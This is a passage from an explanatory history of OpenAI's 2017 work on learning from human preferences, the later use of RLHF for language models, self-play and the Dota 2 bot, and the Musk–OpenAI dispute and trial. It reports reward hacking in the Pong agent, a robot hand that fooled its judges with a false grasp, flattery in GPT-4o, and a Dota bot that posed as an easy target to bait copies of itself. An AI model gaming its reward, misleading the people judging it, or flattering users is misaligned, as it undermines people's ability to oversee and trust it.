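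OpenAI announced the work on 13 June, together with DeepMind's safety team. Its authors included Amodei and Christiano, the two advisers to Open Philanthropy. The main obstacle was cost, since an agent may need thousands of hours of experience and nobody can score all of it. They therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements, and used its predictions as the reward. People had to look at less than 1% of what the agent did. Three processes ran at the same time:

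1. The agent acts, at first randomly, and the reward model scores each step. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total predicted reward.
2. The system shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person chooses the better one, or answers that they are equally good or impossible to compare.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and the improved version scores the agent's next attempts.

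The reward model gives a number to each step, whereas the person only chooses between clips. To connect the two, the system adds up the predicted rewards in each clip, giving the sums R₁ and R₂, and turns them into a probability:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the sums are 2 and 1, the model gives the first clip a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. The less expected choice also changes the model more, because the gradient with respect to the two sums is about 2.7 times as large. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

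Only the difference between the sums matters, so 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. They also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Without that cap, one mistaken click on an obvious pair could produce a very large loss.

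To avoid wasting people's time, the system tried to show them the most informative pairs of clips. It trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their scores to reward the agent. It then collected ten times as many pairs as it needed, had all three models predict the person's choice for each pair, and showed the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues called this method crude, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

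### What the agents learned

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. With 800 comparisons they taught another simulated body to move forward on one leg, and with about 1,300 they taught an agent in the driving game Enduro to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the results don't show how well an untrained person would have done.

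For tasks that already had a reward function, Christiano and colleagues hid it from the agent and used it only to measure the result. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. On eight MuJoCo tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also had a program make comparisons, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 of these did slightly better than those that received the true reward directly. The researchers suggested that the reward model made learning easier by assigning reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward. On one task, which used a four-legged body called Ant, human comparisons worked better than the program's, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the body stood upright.

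The Atari results were more uneven, even though people made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward model could not read it. In Enduro, the agents trained by people beat those trained on the true score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it learns almost nothing from the score at first, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 comparisons by the program matched or came close to those trained on the true score.

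In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on comparisons made by a program never matched agents trained on the game's score. They reached about 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough comparisons. In Qbert, agents trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In its own post, *Learning through human feedback* (2017), DeepMind said the method had failed completely on Qbert and Breakout, and called the Enduro result superhuman. Each result with human judges came from a single run, so small differences may have been luck.

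Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the American minimum wage, and that the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. Reducing the number of comparisons further would therefore have saved little money on these tasks.

### How the reward went wrong

People had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the researchers trained the reward model only on clips from the beginning, the agent later reached situations that no one had judged, and the model sometimes scored them far too highly. In Pong, this produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. Leike and colleagues described this as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. If people had still been comparing clips, they could have marked the long rallies down.

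New comparisons do not help if the judges are mistaken. OpenAI warned that in some tasks the agent learned to trick them. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp. Training reinforced whatever people approved of, and they could not tell the difference from that camera angle, so the agent did not need a plan to deceive them. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. They could do this only because they had noticed the problem, and people are less likely to notice a false success when the result is harder to check, such as a long computer program or a medical answer.

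### From backflips to language models

In 2020, OpenAI used the method to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. It trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries, then used PPO to train the language models against it. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a 12-billion-parameter model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. They preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 70% of the time. The models had also learned to write summaries as long as the limit allowed, because the judges tended to prefer longer ones, and the figure fell to 65% after a correction for length.

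The quality of the judgements mattered a great deal. In an earlier project, OpenAI's judges had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought mediocre. This time OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour so they had no reason to rush, and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers.

OpenAI also tested what happens when a language model is trained too hard to maximize the predicted reward. A penalty normally kept the model close to its starting point, but when the penalty was weak enough, the predicted reward kept rising while people's opinion of the summaries fell. One summary of a post by a man who wondered whether 28 was too old for gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The reward model is itself a neural network, so training against it amounts to a search for text that it scores too highly, much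 as an attacker searches for an image of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon.

In 2022 OpenAI used the same approach for InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used nearly the same method, by then known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Companies still train their models on preferences, though they now often add rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

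The best-known fault of learning from human preferences is flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it agreed with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Users had rated answers honestly, but people often like an answer that agrees with them.

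Researchers now often use language models instead of people to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues warned that the models are less reliable judges than people and that attackers may be able to fool them. They added that people without expert knowledge also have trouble, for example in telling whether a model's instructions for building a bomb would work.

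## Self-play and the Dota 2 bot

In a competitive game the rules determine who wins, so an agent can learn without a person judging its behaviour. But it needs an opponent of similar skill. An agent that starts out playing a champion loses whatever it tries, so it can't tell from the results which moves were better. Against a very weak opponent it always wins and has nothing left to learn. Self-play, which means training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself, keeps the difficulty about right, because the copies are roughly as good as the agent and improve when it does.

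A backgammon program had learned by self-play in the 1990s, and DeepMind had used it in AlphaGo, its Go program. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, pointed out a second advantage. Complex behaviour normally requires a complex training environment, which somebody has to design, but in a competition the opponents make the environment complex. Go, for example, has simple rules, but winning takes complex strategy. Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether the same would hold for physical skills such as balance.

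### The simulated wrestlers

OpenAI announced the results on 11 October 2017. The agents controlled two MuJoCo bodies, the humanoid and the ant, in four games. In sumo, each agent tried to knock the other down or push it out of a ring. The winner received 1,000 points and the loser −1,000. Both received −1,000 for a draw, so standing still was no better than losing. The other games were a race to opposite goals, a contest between a runner and a blocker, and a penalty shoot-out.

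A humanoid that can't stand will almost never win by accident, so the researchers began with a simpler reward, s, for skills such as standing and moving. The agent received α × s at each step and (1 − α) × R at the end of the match, where R was the reward for the result. The researchers lowered α steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in the shoot-out, after which only the result counted. This period was typically 10–15% of training. Halfway through it, a win was worth 500 points, and each step a humanoid spent upright earned 2.5 points instead of 5.

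The agents learned tactics that nobody had designed or rewarded. Sumo humanoids took up a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run an agent charged, and its opponent stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Runners ducked under a blocker's raised arm, and penalty takers darted left and right to fool the keeper. Agents that kept receiving the early reward throughout training did much worse. In sumo they stood and moved towards the centre, and in the shoot-out the kicker carried the ball towards the goal. Both had learned to collect the early reward rather than win.

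The researchers also tested a sumo agent in simulated wind, which it had not encountered in training and could not observe. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, the agent stayed upright, while agents trained to walk by ordinary reinforcement learning fell over immediately. The sumo agent's advantage is not very surprising, because opponents had shoved it throughout its training, whereas nothing had pushed the walkers.

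Self-play worked badly when each agent always met the newest version of its opponent, because one side could get ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues therefore drew opponents at random from earlier versions. Humanoid wrestlers trained against the more recent half of past versions won 63% of their games against agents trained in other ways, compared with 25% for those trained against only the newest. Ants did best when their opponents were drawn from the whole history, winning 50%, compared with 34% for those trained against only the newest.

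After very long training, agents also came to specialize in beating one particular opponent and failed against unfamiliar ones. The remedy was to train three policies together, each against randomly chosen current and past members of the group. Humanoids trained in the group clearly beat those trained alone. The ants gained little, perhaps because they all fought in similar ways.

### Building the Dota 2 bot

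Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march from both bases and fight where they meet. A player earns gold for each last hit, the blow that kills a creep, and can spend it on items that strengthen the hero. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

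In the one-on-one version (1v1), two heroes fight over a single path, or lane. A player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying the first defensive tower. Much of the skill lies in judging distances, timing attacks and deciding when to fight.

OpenAI's bot received data about the heroes, the creeps and the nearby terrain through a programming interface from Valve, the game's maker. It could move, attack or use an item about as often as a human player could. Its reward combined winning with simpler measures such as health and last hits. The team allowed a few dozen sequences of item purchases, called builds, and picked one for the matches. It also trained the bot separately for the opening, before the opponent appears. During the opening, a good player walks in front of the friendly creeps to slow them, so that the fighting starts closer to the player's own tower.

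About ten people worked on the project. One of them, Rafał Józefowicz, who had also worked on the sentiment neuron, spent three months writing a bot by hand. According to Y Combinator's interview with members of the team, *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), a bot trained with machine learning beat it after a week or two of work. Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the project, said that machine learning research had taken perhaps a few person-weeks and that nearly everything else was engineering. The quickest way to improve the bot was usually to run existing algorithms on more computers.

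### From a weak tester to Dendi

Dota players have a matchmaking rating (MMR). In 2017, 15% of players were rated below 1.5k (1,500), 58% below 3k and 99.99% below 7.5k. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives these figures and the results that follow, with the bot's score first.

| Date in 2017 | Opponent | MMR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tester | 1.5k | The tester says he is improving faster than the bot |
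| Early June | The same tester | 1.5k | The bot wins |
| 30 June | Tester | 3k | The bot wins most games |
| 8 July | Semi-professional tester | 7.5k | The bot barely gets its first win |
| 7 August | Blitz, a former professional | 6.2k | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 8.5k | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 8.9k | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | 10k | 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, a top 1v1 player | 8.3k | 6–0 |
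| 11 August | Dendi, a former world champion | 7.3k | 2–0 |

The last matches took place during The International, the game's world championship. On the Monday, Pajkatt won a game by buying a healing item called a magic wand unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was normally good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added that build to the allowed list and trained the bot further.

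On Wednesday the newest version was losing a lot of health at the start of each game. It had learned to pose as an easy target so that copies of itself would attack too eagerly. The team used Monday's bot for the opening and the new one for the rest, and finished combining the two 20 minutes before Arteezy arrived. More self-play later fixed the problem, because the copies learned not to take the bait. The bot that beat Dendi on stage on Friday won 60% of its games against Thursday's version.

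### How strong the bot was

According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), published on the day of the Dendi match, the bot beat the best professionals "under standard tournament rules". OpenAI later added that it had not simplified 1v1 for the bot, and that some tournaments include 1v1. But both players had to play Shadow Fiend, one of more than a hundred heroes. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) called the conditions very limited and unlike real competitions, which are mostly five-a-side (5v5).

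The bot also had exact game data, so it did not have to read the screen. Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher, guessed this in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* before OpenAI confirmed it. He thought that limiting the bot to a human number of actions per minute would matter little, because its advantage came from moving precisely and knowing the exact value of every health bar. A person can look up the same numbers but can't attend to all of them at once.

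OpenAI also called the bot "undefeated" over the week against many top professionals. That is true if one counts matches rather than single games, and only matches against each day's newest version. Pajkatt won a game on Monday, and Sumail beat Wednesday's bot 2–1 after losing to Thursday's.

OpenAI also said that the bot had learned from scratch without imitation, which looks doubtful for the opening of the game. Greg Brockman told Y Combinator that he had first trained a network to copy creep blocking from recordings of human games, and that a colleague then improved it with reinforcement learning. He did not say whether this version played on stage, but if it did, OpenAI's description was wrong about that part of the bot.

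Musk wrote on Twitter that the game was vastly more complex than chess or Go. This is fair for the full game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) gives about 20,000 decisions per match, compared with 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. But the bot played a much smaller game, with one hero in one lane, and usually destroyed the tower within ten minutes. Irpan thought the result was awesome but probably involved few new research ideas. AlphaGo had combined several techniques in a new way, whereas he suspected that OpenAI had applied a standard algorithm, probably PPO, to a contest that rewarded precise control more than long-term planning. He was right about PPO, and Sidor's account of the work supports the rest.

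The public soon found the bot's weaknesses. OpenAI let visitors to The International play more than 1,000 games against it and try anything they liked. Three kinds of trick worked:

- **Creep pulling:** the player repeatedly lured newly arrived enemy creeps into a chase around the map. With dozens of them out of the fight, the bot's tower eventually fell.
- **Early speed:** two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made the player's hero much faster than the bot's. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then had to use the lead to get a second.
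- **Early razes:** Shadow Fiend's raze ability damages a small area at a fixed distance. Several players rated 6k–7k landed three to five of them in quick succession and killed the bot before it had gained a level.

Copies of the bot rarely or never tried these tricks, so it had little or no practice against them. The wrestlers had failed in a similar way against unfamiliar opponents. OpenAI thought it could fix each weakness, as it had done with the early wand, but that the full game would need a system that could handle situations it had never seen.

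OpenAI Five, a team of five agents trained mainly by self-play with PPO, beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. They played a version of the full game limited to 17 heroes. Berner and colleagues credited the win mainly to using existing methods on a far larger scale, with up to 1,536 graphics processors (GPUs) for training, whereas Irpan had expected the full game to need new ideas.

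### Computing power and "the triggering event"

The project persuaded OpenAI's leaders that they needed far more money. On 12 June 2017 Sutskever told Musk by email that every Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, although the experiments involved only 1v1 games and very small networks. He asked for ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. He also called self-play "a key path to AGI", arguing that equally capable agents, whether children or superintelligences, will always challenge one another, and that the way to win is to become more intelligent "without bound". His argument depends on the game continuing to reward greater intelligence, which one lane of Dota may not do for long.

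A month later Sutskever proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that the hardware would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run it for a year, well above the $10 million a year that Open Philanthropy had just promised. He thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. In December 2025, OpenAI signed a deal for $10 billion of chips with Cerebras alone.

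In the same email, Sutskever made forecasts for the next three years, to July 2020. He expected robotics to be "completely solved", AI to prove a long-standing theorem and win programming competitions consistently, and convincing chatbots to exist. Most of this happened, but late, and robotics remains unsolved. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, an OpenAI system solved every problem at the 2025 world finals of the main university programming contest, and AI proved several famous conjectures in 2026. Sutskever also thought that by 2021 an overnight experiment might have enough computing power to produce AGI, and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four years. In May 2026 Brockman testified in the trial between Musk and OpenAI that AI was 80% of the way to AGI, according to Lopatto and Lawler (2026) in The Verge.

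Brockman told the court that the first Dota bot had trained on 16 processor cores, and that each week the team doubled the number of cores and the bot became twice as good. "There was no limit," he said. He was recalling events from nine years earlier, and "twice as good" is hard to measure. In 2017 OpenAI had credited the bot's steady improvement to new features and better algorithms as well as scale. But his testimony is consistent with Sutskever's emails, and it helps explain why a win in a restricted game mattered so much within OpenAI.

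Microsoft supplied much of the computing power at a discount. Under a 2016 deal, OpenAI paid $10 million for cloud services with a list price of $60 million. When the Dota project needed more computing power, Musk "personally called" Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who agreed to a further discount, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers quoted in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*. Brockman accepted in court that he could not have made that call himself, but said Altman had also been working to get computing power.

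A few weeks after the win, Altman asked Nadella for help with 5v5, which he thought would need about $300 million of computing at list prices. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, Microsoft's managers estimated they would lose about $150 million on it and turned it down. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated the company as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". OpenAI Five eventually trained on Google's cloud, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

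### The for-profit talks

Messages show that OpenAI's leaders were discussing a for-profit company before the Dendi match. On 13 July Brockman reported that Musk thought a non-profit had been right at first but might no longer be, and that he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Brockman proposed a for-profit company for research and hardware, starting in 2018. On the night of the match, Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." *Could anything but profit steer AI* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever later testified that the Dota victory began the discussion. The win seems instead to have turned a general intention into a negotiation.

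The founders soon disagreed about control. Brockman testified that Altman suggested equal shares for himself, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, and that Musk refused. By early September Musk wanted 50–60%. In an email that month he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He had in mind a board of 12 to 16 people on which he would eventually have about a quarter of the influence. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies for the purpose.

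Five days later Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", regardless of his current intentions. They also asked Altman why he was so keen to be chief executive, and admitted that the prospect of making money within a few years had influenced their decisions. Musk replied that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying with the non-profit. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Musk later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left in February 2018 when the others refused.

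### The trial

OpenAI published most of these messages in December 2024, while Musk was suing it, to show that he had wanted a for-profit company himself and had left because he could not control it. The emails support much of this, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and its summary quoted what Musk wrote about having initial control but left out his promise that this control would soon shrink.

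Musk testified that he had never opposed a for-profit arm that served the non-profit. He said that he gave about $38 million because everyone had agreed that OpenAI would be a charity, and that Altman and Brockman then enriched themselves at its expense. His best evidence was Brockman's private journal. In September 2017, Brockman called the situation "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and wondered what would bring him $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, Brockman wrote that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end".

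OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk had taken the extracts out of context. Brockman told the court that the journal was a stream of thoughts that sometimes contradicted one another. That may explain the remark about $1 billion, but it's a weaker answer to the November entry, which describes what the two men had just told Musk. The two accounts are also compatible, since Musk could have wanted a for-profit company under his control while the others misled him about their plans to form one without him.

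The jury in Oakland did not have to choose between them because it found on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. Its role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding the same day and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk had argued that he had nothing to sue over in 2018 or 2020, because suspecting that someone might steal your car is different from having it stolen. He said the theft came in 2023, when Microsoft made its larger investment. He called the verdict "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.
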